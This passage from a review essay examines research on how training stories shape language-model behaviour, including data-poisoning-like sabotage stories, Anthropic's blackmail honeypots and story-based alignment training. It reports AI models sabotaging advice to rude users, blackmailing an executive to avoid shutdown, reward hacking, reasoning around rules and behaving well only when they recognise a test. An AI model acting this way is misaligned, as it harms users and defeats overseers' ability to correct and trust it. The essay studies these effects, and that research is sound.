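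Such a result could have a less sinister cause. A user who swears at the Assistant after hearing its advice seems to be rejecting it, and a model that tends to agree with users might take the advice back. To rule this out, the researchers also wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions a past allergic reaction to the painkiller naproxen and asks about Thai food. The user then calls the Assistant's writing dull and robotic, and asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen is related to naproxen and could cause another reaction.

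GPT-4.1 trained with 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the unsafe option to rude users in all four scenarios of this kind, at rates from 8.4% to 64.4%. But with 100 sabotage stories the rate stayed near zero, so the 16% figure for GPT-4.1 depends on the open-ended conversations, where sabotage is harder to distinguish from giving in. Giving in can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on harmless stories hardly ever did it, but the sabotage stories might have made the model more likely to give in.

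The results from Kimi-K2.6 are better evidence that a hundred stories can be enough. After training on that number, it gave harmful advice in 18.6% of the open-ended conversations with rude users and chose the unsafe option in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases in the fixed scenarios. Its results were also messier, since even when trained only on harmless stories, it recommended ibuprofen to 12.6% of rude users, often as a fallback if acetaminophen didn't work.

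### A dislike that no one mentions

In the sabotage stories, the helper's harmful advice appears in the dialogue. For the second experiment, the researchers put the trait only in the narration. The helpers give good advice about spreadsheets and never say how they feel about spreadsheets, but their body language suggests an attitude. One helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke when someone asks about named ranges.

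Two language models screened the stories, and the researchers discarded any that either model flagged for naming a preference in the narration. A phrase such as "a flash of distaste" was enough to exclude a story, while "Her grip tightened on the pen, knuckles pale" was acceptable. Each training set had 4,000 stories. In one set, the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support, and in another these preferences were reversed. A third set had neutral narration.

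The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 which of two tasks it would prefer. The table gives the probability that it chose the first.

| Choice | Before training | Neutral narration | Helpers like spreadsheets | Helpers dislike spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spreadsheets or emotional support** | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| **Logic puzzles or comforting books and media** | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |

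No helper in the stories turns down a spreadsheet, so the model can't have copied that choice. It had to go from a description of a tightened grip to stating a preference. The second row covers tasks that were not in the stories. On those tasks, stories where the helper seemed to like spreadsheets moved the model 25 percentage points from the neutral result, while stories where the helper seemed to dislike them moved it only four. In this comparison, mainly the liking spread to new tasks.

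The researchers got a similar result with Latin and botany. Before training, Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin tasks over botany tasks with a probability of 36%. This rose to 81% after training on stories whose helpers seemed to like Latin and fell to 22% after training on stories whose helpers seemed to dislike it. The effect extended to choosing Ancient Greek over zoology (84% after the first set of stories and 28% after the second) and, less strongly, linguistics over geology (77% and 62%).

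Stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets raised GPT-4.1's probability of choosing spreadsheets from 24% to 67%. Stories about helpers who disliked spreadsheets lowered it to 19%, but neutral stories also made the model much less likely to choose spreadsheets, so the helpers' body language may have had little to do with the drop.

All of these figures come from forced choices in which the model answered with a single letter. The researchers did not test whether a model that "disliked" spreadsheets mentioned this unprompted or gave worse help with them. Chetvergov and colleagues found that a model's values carry over less well to what it writes spontaneously.

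### Characters who resemble the Assistant

Characters in novels and films behave in contradictory ways, and a model can't adopt all of their habits at once. To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories. Half had a friendly, helpful character who mentioned bees after hearing "don't do that", and the other half had a contrasting character who mentioned crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

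When the contrasting character was dismissive and unhelpful, the Assistant adopted the helpful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smallest when the contrasting character was a polite person asking for help, with about 30% for the helpful character's animal and 20% for the other's. Sarcastic helpers, saboteurs and helpers who acted more like equals also had less influence than the standard helper. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect. It also appeared when the researchers used a rude outburst as the trigger and had the characters switch to pirate talk or Shakespearean English.

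The Assistant had learned the other characters' habits too. When the researchers told a model to act dismissively or sarcastically, it tended to bring up the animal of the character with that trait. Telling a model to act as a saboteur or an equal had a weaker effect and mostly suppressed the helpful character's habit.

Another experiment varied how closely the model resembled one type of character, who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers added these features to the model's instructions one at a time, starting with either the sarcasm or the French. In both cases, the model showed that character's habit more often and the ordinary helper's less often as they added more features.

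The effect doesn't require assistant training. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the plain text of the stories. They then used sample dialogues to get it to play either a helpful assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The assistant picked up more from helpful characters, and Fred picked up more from sarcastic and dismissive ones.

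Children may learn from stories in a similar way. Larsen and her colleagues suggested that some children took little from a book about sharing because they didn't see its animal characters as similar to themselves. For the Assistant, though, whether a character is an AI seems to matter less than whether it has a similar manner and role. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI systems did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. This is a little surprising, since some developers, including Anthropic, write training stories specifically about well-behaved AI.

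### Characters from elite universities

A helpful character and a dismissive one differ in many ways besides helpfulness, and the researchers couldn't control all of them. They had more control in an experiment on where characters went to university. A language model wrote stories in which the helper had something from a university, such as a sweatshirt or a mug, with a placeholder for the university's name. The researchers filled in elite universities, such as Yale or MIT, in one version of the training data and less prestigious ones, such as Wichita State, in the other. The two versions were otherwise identical.

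When someone in these stories says they are confused, helpers from elite universities and helpers from other universities start mentioning different animals (otters or octopuses). GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' animal in 21.7%. The elite characters had more influence in all six versions of this experiment, but the difference ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points depending on the animals and the amount of narration. With Kimi-K2.6, a higher learning rate (which makes each training step change the weights more) almost removed the difference (26.5% against 23.3%).

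The last experiment comes closest to testing values in the usual sense. One character in each story argues either that protecting future generations should be a top moral priority or that people alive today should come first. In one training set, characters from elite universities argue for future generations and the others argue for people alive today. A second set reverses this, and a third assigns universities at random. After training, the models answered open questions about moral priorities and chose between pairs of fictional charities. The table shows how often they favored future generations. For charities, the figures are average probabilities.

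| Training | GPT-4.1, open questions | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi-K2.6, open questions | Kimi-K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| **Universities assigned at random** | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| **Elite characters defend the future** | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| **Elite characters defend the present** | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

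The last two rows are the fair comparison because their stories differ only in the names of the universities. In all four columns, the models favored the future more when the elite characters did. But the stories with randomly assigned universities also raised GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the future-focused charity, from 16.3% to 69.2%, even though they gave equal space to both sides. That increase is about twice the difference that the universities made.

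The random assignment also shows that the effect was uneven. GPT-4.1's answers to the open questions shifted mainly when elite characters defended the future, but its preferences among charities shifted mainly when they defended the present. Kimi-K2.6 favored future-focused charities slightly more after elite characters had argued for the present than after the random assignment. So prestige seems to influence which side a model takes, but some other feature of the stories also had a large effect, which the researchers don't explain.

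The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the network represents the Assistant as something like an elite graduate, perhaps because it is an expert on so many subjects. When they asked ChatGPT where it would have gone to university, it often said MIT. Another possibility is that the models trusted graduates of famous universities more. The researchers doubt this because Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility made little difference to whether a model came to believe an implanted fact, although the documents in that work didn't set one source against another.

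### Copied words or similar internal states

A skeptic could say that a model learns much simpler patterns from these stories. If "crow" often appears soon after "don't", the model may repeat that pattern in a chat without representing any character.

The sabotage experiment is hard to explain this way, since both the insults and the bad advice used different words in each situation. The spreadsheet experiment is also hard to explain, because the model later stated a preference that was never stated in the stories. In the experiments with rival characters, the same trigger came before both bees and crows, so a link between words can't explain why the Assistant usually chose the helpful character's animal. When the researchers put the trigger in the user's first message, although it always came later in the stories, the habit still appeared, but less often.

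These arguments rule out the repetition of particular words better than they rule out every shallow pattern. A model could, for example, have linked bees to a friendly tone and crows to a curt one, without anything that deserves the name of a character. The researchers' own explanation allows for this. They write L_T(x) for the network's internal state just after the trigger T has appeared in a text x. Training on the stories teaches the network to follow that state with the behavior B:

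L_T(story) → B

In a conversation, the network is in a different state, L_T(chat). The more this state resembles the one in the stories, the more likely the network is to produce B. A helpful Assistant that has just been told "don't" resembles a helpful character who has just been told the same thing, even if the character is a person in a kitchen rather than an AI in a chat.

The explanation fits the experiment with sarcasm, lists and French, where the habit became more frequent as the resemblance grew. But the researchers did not measure these internal states or say how to calculate their similarity. They infer that the Assistant resembles elite graduates because it adopts more of their habits, and then use the resemblance to explain why it adopts more of them. To avoid this circular reasoning, someone would have to measure the similarity inside the network first and then predict which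 characters will have the most influence.

### A challenge to the Persona Selection Model

Marks and colleagues propose a different account, the Persona Selection Model. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many real and fictional characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. To predict the effect of training a model on a response, they recommend asking what sort of character would give it, because the Assistant will become more like that character. For example, some models that researchers trained to slip security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people. This fits the account, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious.

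This way of thinking doesn't obviously predict story imprinting. During training, the Assistant's response is a story, and people who write about someone obsessed with crows needn't be obsessed with crows themselves. There is also no familiar type of person who mentions crows whenever somebody forbids something, so the network can't have selected one from its pretraining data.

Marks and colleagues wrote their essay seven months before *Story Imprinting* appeared, but it suggests a reply. They discuss the idea that fine-tuning works roughly like updating on evidence, with the network giving more weight to the assumptions that best predicted the training text. Thousands of stories in which helpful people bring up crows would then be evidence that helpful people in general do so. Because the network already represents the Assistant as helpful, it would come to predict that the Assistant brings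 up crows too.

They also cite a model trained on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, without having seen any examples. A network can therefore act on what it has only read about a character. The crow stories go further, because they aren't about the Assistant.

This reply would explain why a dismissive prompt brings out the dismissive character's habit, and why the affinity effect also appears in a base model. But it changes the original account, in which training only refines one character that the network had already learned to simulate. Training would now give a new habit to a whole class of characters, including the Assistant. The two explanations would then be similar, since a network's internal state presumably includes some representation of who is speaking.

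The reply also comes after the result, which makes it less convincing. A critic raised this problem about the original evidence in an online discussion with Marks and colleagues. The critic argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so the Persona Selection Model could have explained the result equally well if training on such code had not made models malicious. A co-author of the essay answered that the code looked deliberately harmful, and that another result had only one natural reading. In that case, training a model to use outdated bird names made it answer as if it were living in the 19th century. The critic disputed the first point but admitted that the bird result was harder to dismiss.

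### Learning a belief from brief reactions

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) used beliefs about the self to test whether a trait transfers more strongly when the model expresses it in its own voice than when it reads about it in someone else. They started from a theory used in cognitive behavioral therapy that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them.

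Wu and colleagues trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The models then took a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers concentrated on five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why something happened or what the person would remember about it.

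Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. The shift was more specific than general gloom or cheerfulness. When a model trained on a negative belief gave a negative reply, it usually favored the belief it had trained on, although models trained on "unlovable" moved more towards "worthless".

Copied wording explains only part of this. None of the 576 possible replies appeared in the training text, and only 1.7% shared five or more consecutive words with it. In one model, the replies most similar to the training text gained 39 points, but the least similar still gained 15.

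The belief also affected tasks unrelated to the training. Some models trained on reactions from someone who felt incapable, and others on reactions from someone who felt capable. When "I don't know" wasn't an option, both groups got about the same number of factual questions right. When it was, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both groups could answer. As with the spreadsheet stories, the models learned an attitude that the text hardly ever stated.

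Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of a person called Sam. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies and 16.5 for Sam's thoughts. Two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. The Persona Selection Model would predict a larger shift from the model's own replies, because they are direct evidence about the character it plays. But Sam's thoughts had at least three-quarters as much effect, which supports the finding that traits can also pass from other people.

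The belief depended less on circumstances than a person's might. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the shift remained when the researchers replaced the situation with a neutral prompt. After they subtracted that part, the shift was only 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give certain replies, whatever the situation. During training, the researchers also instructed the models to act as an ordinary person talking to a counselor, and the shift was smaller without that instruction.

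### Dilution and memory of the stories

Stories make up only part of the text that developers use to train a model, so the traits in them compete with everything else. In *Story Imprinting*, some simple habits survived when the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training data. But when they trained the base model on the rival characters together with text more like normal pretraining data, the traits transferred much more weakly. Even a hundred stories out of 6,000 is a far larger share of the training data than one fable among trillions of tokens. The study's stories were also far more uniform than real fiction, with the same kind of character doing the same odd thing in thousands of settings.

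The experiments don't show what the models remembered of the stories, because the researchers didn't ask the models to continue a story, answer questions about one or tell a training story from a lure. The closest check was a filter for replies that turned into fiction, with stage directions or named speakers. The researchers excluded those replies from the results and didn't compare them with the training stories.

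*Story Imprinting* attributes the habit of giving harmful advice after an insult to generalization, not memorization. The tests show that the models generalized, but they could have memorized the stories too. In most of the experiments, the models trained on each story only once, and Huang and colleagues found that small models could recite very little after a single exposure. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 are much larger, so that finding may not apply to them. This would be fairly easy to check because the researchers have released their data. Someone could train a model on the story about the test kitchen, see whether it adopts the crow habit, and then ask it what was in the bowls.

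## Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI

The characters in *Story Imprinting* were human, and most of their habits were arbitrary. Anthropic has used stories about AI characters to make its Claude models behave better in situations that their safety training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues describe this work in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026.

Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI began as a response to a problem with blackmail. In a test that Anthropic released in 2025, an AI system reads the email of an invented company. In The Next Web's account, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut the system down when it finds out from his messages that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials. Two similar tests give the AI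 a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave.

### Falling back on fictional AI

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now favor the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model works alone and uses software tools. They suggest that when the safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI character would probably do next, and in science fiction an AI about to be shut down often fights back.

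To check the first two explanations, Anthropic ran a smaller version of the later training stages on a smaller model. Misconduct fell slightly and then leveled off, whereas it should have risen if those stages had been teaching the model to blackmail people.

They also changed the AI's name in the research sabotage test. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved least when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, though still quite often. According to the blogger 152334h, in *Some Notes on Alignment Blogs*, the other names were David and Goliath, and the model misbehaved most often with Goliath. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model behaves worse when it becomes detached from the Claude character that safety training shaped.

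The name test is good evidence that this character matters, but it doesn't show what replaces it. A model that fell back on ruthless humans from thrillers would give the same result. The test also covers only one scenario, as 152334h points out, and the name "Goliath" may itself suggest a menacing character. Anthropic made a stronger claim in public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the problem mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

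*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* offers some outside support for the more general claim that pretraining influences how a model behaves in situations its later training doesn't cover. The researchers paired troubling passages in small models' pretraining data with moral commentary. The models acted on the values in that commentary even when later training left those values out. However, the texts weren't stories about AI.

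### Two sets of stories

Stories about well-behaved AIs might help if stories about badly behaved ones are the problem. For the first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had a base model write stories. Its prompt contained Anthropic's constitution, followed by a statement that Claude had written a story about a superintelligent AI that lived by this document, and then a title for the model to continue from. The stories totaled 14 million tokens and were clearly fictional. The researchers did not ask the model for anything resembling the honeypots.

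The researchers then trained another base model on the stories, followed by a general set of chats. This model misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than one trained only on the chats.

For a later experiment, they generated about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, which portrayed AI with what they call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. None of these stories targeted the honeypots either, and many were about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. This time the researchers added the stories to documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. The experiments made different comparisons:

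| Training text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **14 million tokens of stories** | No stories or documents | Significantly less misconduct |
| **About 12,000 stories plus documents on the constitution** | The documents without these stories | Misconduct 1.3 to 3 times lower |
| **A large set of documents with an emphasis on positive stories** | No stories or documents | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

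Only the second row gives an estimate of what stories add to the documents. The most impressive result, the fall from 65% to 19%, came from training on the combined data. In another run, training on over 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%.

Even the second comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the stories from the effect of more text. Blackmail kept falling as the researchers enlarged the training set, up to 350 million tokens, and adding 30 million tokens of stories enlarges it too. If the documents alone came to 300 million tokens, a tenth more text probably wouldn't cut misconduct to a third. If they came to 30 million, the stories would double the amount of text, and size could explain much more of the drop. A fairer comparison would add 30 million tokens of more documents instead of stories.

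The first experiment has a similar weakness, since the comparison model did not train on any extra stories. 152334h wonders whether any text would have changed the model a lot under the same training settings. This is a real possibility, since even neutral narration changed how often GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets in *Story Imprinting*. Stories about AI systems doing routine work, with no moral choices, would be a better control. The name test could also help, because if the stories improve the model's idea of AI in general, they should also improve its behavior when the AI is called David.

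These results may not carry over to other models. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on documents about a five-rule constitution, then on sample answers and with reinforcement learning. The model learned the rules but did no better on a test from the same blackmail research, and two of the three versions did somewhat worse. Their constitution was much cruder than Anthropic's, and one of its rules was about which cheeses to prefer.

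Anthropic's released models provide less evidence about stories than their scores suggest. According to Kutasov and colleagues, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests. But Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios much like the tests. Anthropic left the full results out of its safety report for Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test.

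### Why the stories narrate reasons

The miller fable describes what the miller does but not what he thinks. A version in the style of Anthropic's stories would have him weigh an afternoon's lost trade against the widow's coin, notice his own irritation, and decide to go anyway. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to show the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct, and narration can describe a character's decisions and emotions in a way that a chat reply usually can't. They expected the model to infer that the character beneath the Assistant has the same psychological skills as the characters in the stories, and they expected these skills to carry over to new situations, as they might in a mentally healthy person.

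Anthropic's experiments with chat data made this plausible. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the Assistant resists a honeypot much like the test, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the Assistant's ethics and values, it fell to about 3%. Another set of chats worked as well with far less text, even though the user faced the dilemma in those chats and the Assistant only gave advice. As a final step in making that set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

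Rewriting an answer can improve many things besides its reasons, so these results don't isolate the effect of explanation. Khursheed and colleagues tried to isolate it by writing three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from American interests. The models behaved much the same whichever constitution was used. However, "America's lead in AI depends on trust" is an odd reason not to help anyone cause serious harm, and a better reason might have worked better.

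Nobody has isolated which features of the stories matter. Kutasov and colleagues believe the focus on psychological health does, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough. Testing this would require two versions of each story with the same events, one with the inner monologue and one without, much as *Story Imprinting* varied the narration in its spreadsheet stories.

Further results from Wu and colleagues suggest that an expressed attitude's effect on conduct may depend heavily on the model. When a user pushed back, versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the "worthless" reactions changed their answers 19 to 23 percentage points more often than versions trained on the opposite belief. In two other models, the difference was only about one point.

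The narration may also have affected how Claude writes. 152334h complains that recent Claude models keep explaining their characters' motives in fiction instead of letting events reveal them, and suspects that stories like these are the cause. That would be stylistic memorization, but so far the link is only a reader's guess.

### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues trained many experimental models, each on a different set of documents about the constitution and then on a small amount of ordinary chat. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to give better open-ended answers and to blackmail less. The researchers concluded that the models had to some extent internalized the constitution rather than simply memorizing it.

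If gist and detail were cleanly separate, some models should have behaved well while knowing little about what the constitution says. But the models also differed in how many tokens they had trained on. More documents could improve recall and conduct separately, just as more hours at school can improve both spelling and arithmetic even if neither skill depends on the other. A more informative test would compare models trained on equal amounts of text to see whether those with better recall still behaved better.

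The smaller training sets weren't random samples of the larger ones, so they differed in content as well as size. Kutasov and colleagues expect this to have had little effect. 152334h finds the difference in content more worrying and asks how it came about.

In another experiment, they turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the Assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered more facts about the constitution and invented fewer than models trained on the chats. The gap was much smaller on open-ended questions. So recall can change a lot while expressed values change little, although chat training may have hidden a difference in values by helping models answer open-ended questions.

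None of these tests measured memory for wording. Knowing that the constitution asks Claude to be honest is a kind of gist, even if it is also a fact about the document. The results therefore concern two kinds of meaning, what a text says and the disposition it recommends, and do not show whether either depends on verbatim memory.

Good answers to open-ended questions don't prove that a model has deeply internalized a belief, either. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as by making a program exit before its tests can run. The model endorsed this view across many kinds of questions and maintained it in debates. In earlier work, telling a model during training that such hacks were acceptable had stopped it from becoming more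 harmful in general when it learned to hack. The documents didn't have that effect. After learning to hack, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't.

Jose and Stastny had more success when the documents linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Models trained on these documents adopted those views once they learned to hack. The documents seemed able to create a new association but not to override an old one. If that holds more widely, training on stories about good AI is the harder case, because it has to counteract what the model learned from the many stories about bad AI it has already read.

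### A document repeated thousands of times

The constitution is also an unusual text to test memory with. *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its models. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the published version at over 35,000 tokens. A training set of 300 million tokens about it would be roughly 8,000 times as long as the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues prompted Claude to write the training documents and to quote the constitution directly where that made sense, so the same sentences could recur in many of them.

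A model can recite such a text. In late 2025, before Anthropic had published the constitution, a user named Richard Weiss recovered a long version of it from Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that he first noticed what looked like hallucinated fragments of a document about the model's soul. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), she said the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, but called most of them "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

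A single story among 12,000 gets no such repetition, and Huang and colleagues' small models could recite hardly anything they had seen only once. But a text seen once can still leave a trace. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo 2 that had seen certain documents once with versions that had not. Nine-tenths of the statistical difference between them remained after all later training. However, the documents with the strongest trace before the later training were often not the ones with the strongest trace afterwards.

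A model could recite the constitution but be unable to retell any of the stories that helped shape its conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't test this, because its recall questions are about the constitution. To test it, researchers could ask the same models about individual stories, using similar stories that weren't used in training as lures, and compare the scores with the models' conduct.

### Effects of reinforcement learning

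To see whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model and trained each further with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. One version had trained only on general chats and examples of tool use. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had also trained on high-quality chats about harmlessness or about Claude's values. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others.

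Reinforcement learning also improved factual recall without improving the open-ended scores, which the researchers say they can't fully explain. According to 152334h's notes, scores on the constitution tests rose only in the versions that had trained on the documents. Perhaps the extra training made it easier for the models to use knowledge they already had, much as reasoning before answering helped models recall stored facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests. This is the second case in which recall changed but the expressed values did not. The hypothesis about stories requires the opposite pattern, in which the values hold up while recall is poor.

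This reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents encouraged. Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when the two conflict. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been reworded as math problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for versions trained on a constitution. By 120 steps, those versions gave harmful answers almost as often as the original. They first reasoned that their rules didn't apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original. In one case, the reason was that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The constitution still influenced the reasoning, but mainly by giving the model something to explain away. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages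 it, and OpenAI researchers have reported that the effects of similar document training often fade during later stages of training.

### What "Claude" believes and what "you" believe

After training on the documents, the models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. The gap persisted when they added high-quality chats in which the Assistant answered in line with the constitution, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

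The documents may have taught the model facts about somebody called Claude without making all of those facts true of the Assistant, much as a child can say what George Washington did about the cherry tree but still lie about peeking at a toy. This interpretation fits the name test, in which the model behaved better when the scenario called it Claude. Stories about unnamed AIs might help close the gap if they change the model's expectations of AI in general, but the experiments didn't compare the gap with and without stories.

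But the "you" answers may be less about the model itself than they sound. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models' statements about themselves match their behavior. Other models' answers about themselves tracked a model's behavior more closely (0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking it about itself. The researchers conclude that models have a theory of how AI behaves rather than knowledge of themselves.

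If that applies here, a question about Claude may lead the model to recall what the documents said, while a question about "you" leads it to draw on a generic picture of an AI assistant. The gap would then be between two descriptions, and neither would have to match what the model does when it finds the emails about Kyle Johnson's affair. Comparing both sets of answers with the same model's behavior would show which, if either, predicts it.

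## Whether accounts of good and bad AI carry over to new situations

In Anthropic's experiments, models trained on stories behaved better even in tests that didn't resemble those stories. Psychologists call this far transfer, as opposed to near transfer, in which a learner applies a lesson to a situation much like the original one. A model trained on the miller fable would show near transfer if it advised a baker to give back a customer's extra coin. It would show far transfer if it reported its own unnoticed mistake while working alone on a program. Far transfer is better evidence that a model has learned the moral, because near transfer could come from learning what to do in one kind of scenario.

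Two research groups measured transfer using the same collection of documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, but they reached quite different conclusions about how useful such documents are.

### Documents written to match a test

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch to test whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. Like Kutasov and colleagues, they suspected that models imitate the badly behaved AI systems described in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, and the researchers varied only the text about AI.

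The researchers first built a test. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety and write 2,671 questions about dilemmas an AI might face, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers want or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety.

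For each of the first 2,671 questions, other language models then wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation made the good choice, and about as many in which it made the bad one. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction passages or film synopses. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

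In some models, the researchers spread the documents throughout training, and they made up about 1% of the training text. In others, the documents appeared only in the last billion tokens and made up half of that text. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option when told they were an AI. The last column shows the results after further training on 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

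| Change to the training text | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched questions, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| **Most text about AI removed** | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| **Bad AI, throughout** | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| **Bad AI, at the end** | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |
| **Good AI, throughout** | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| **Good AI, at the end** | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

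Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. The filter used for the removal was crude because it had to catch nearly every negative portrayal. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, including a news report on a public discussion of the ethics of military AI.

The starting rate of 44.7% probably makes the original model sound worse than it was. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, and this model was also the most inclined to pick an answer by its position. The bad options are obvious to a stronger model. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to tell the options apart. But guessing can't explain why bad examples at the end of training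 raised the rate to 73.5%.

The results for the textbook questions show that the models hadn't just memorized the right answer to each dilemma. But this is a test of fairly near transfer, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same themes, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

Other tests suggest the effect was narrow. The good documents hardly changed the models' answers on a questionnaire about five broad personality traits. They did lower scores for psychopathy and manipulativeness, but chat training removed most of that difference. The documents also gave no protection when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful advice about medicine, investing or extreme sports. All the models then gave harmful answers on other subjects too. One model trained on the good documents and then on risky financial advice recommended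 "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

### Huckleberry Finn's AI companion

Tice and colleagues also tried longer stories. One training set contained classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, travels with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Another contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented word. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents that matched the questions, even though the rewritten novels had about 880 million tokens and the matching documents had 500 million.

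This comparison favors the matched documents, because the novels don't involve shutdowns or successors. The researchers suggest that much of the text in fiction is scenery and plot, or that a small model can't generalize from a gentle companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor. Narvaez and colleagues' third graders had similar trouble with stories whose events differed. A fairer test would use novels whose characters face the same dilemmas as the AI in the short documents.

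### The same documents in a larger model

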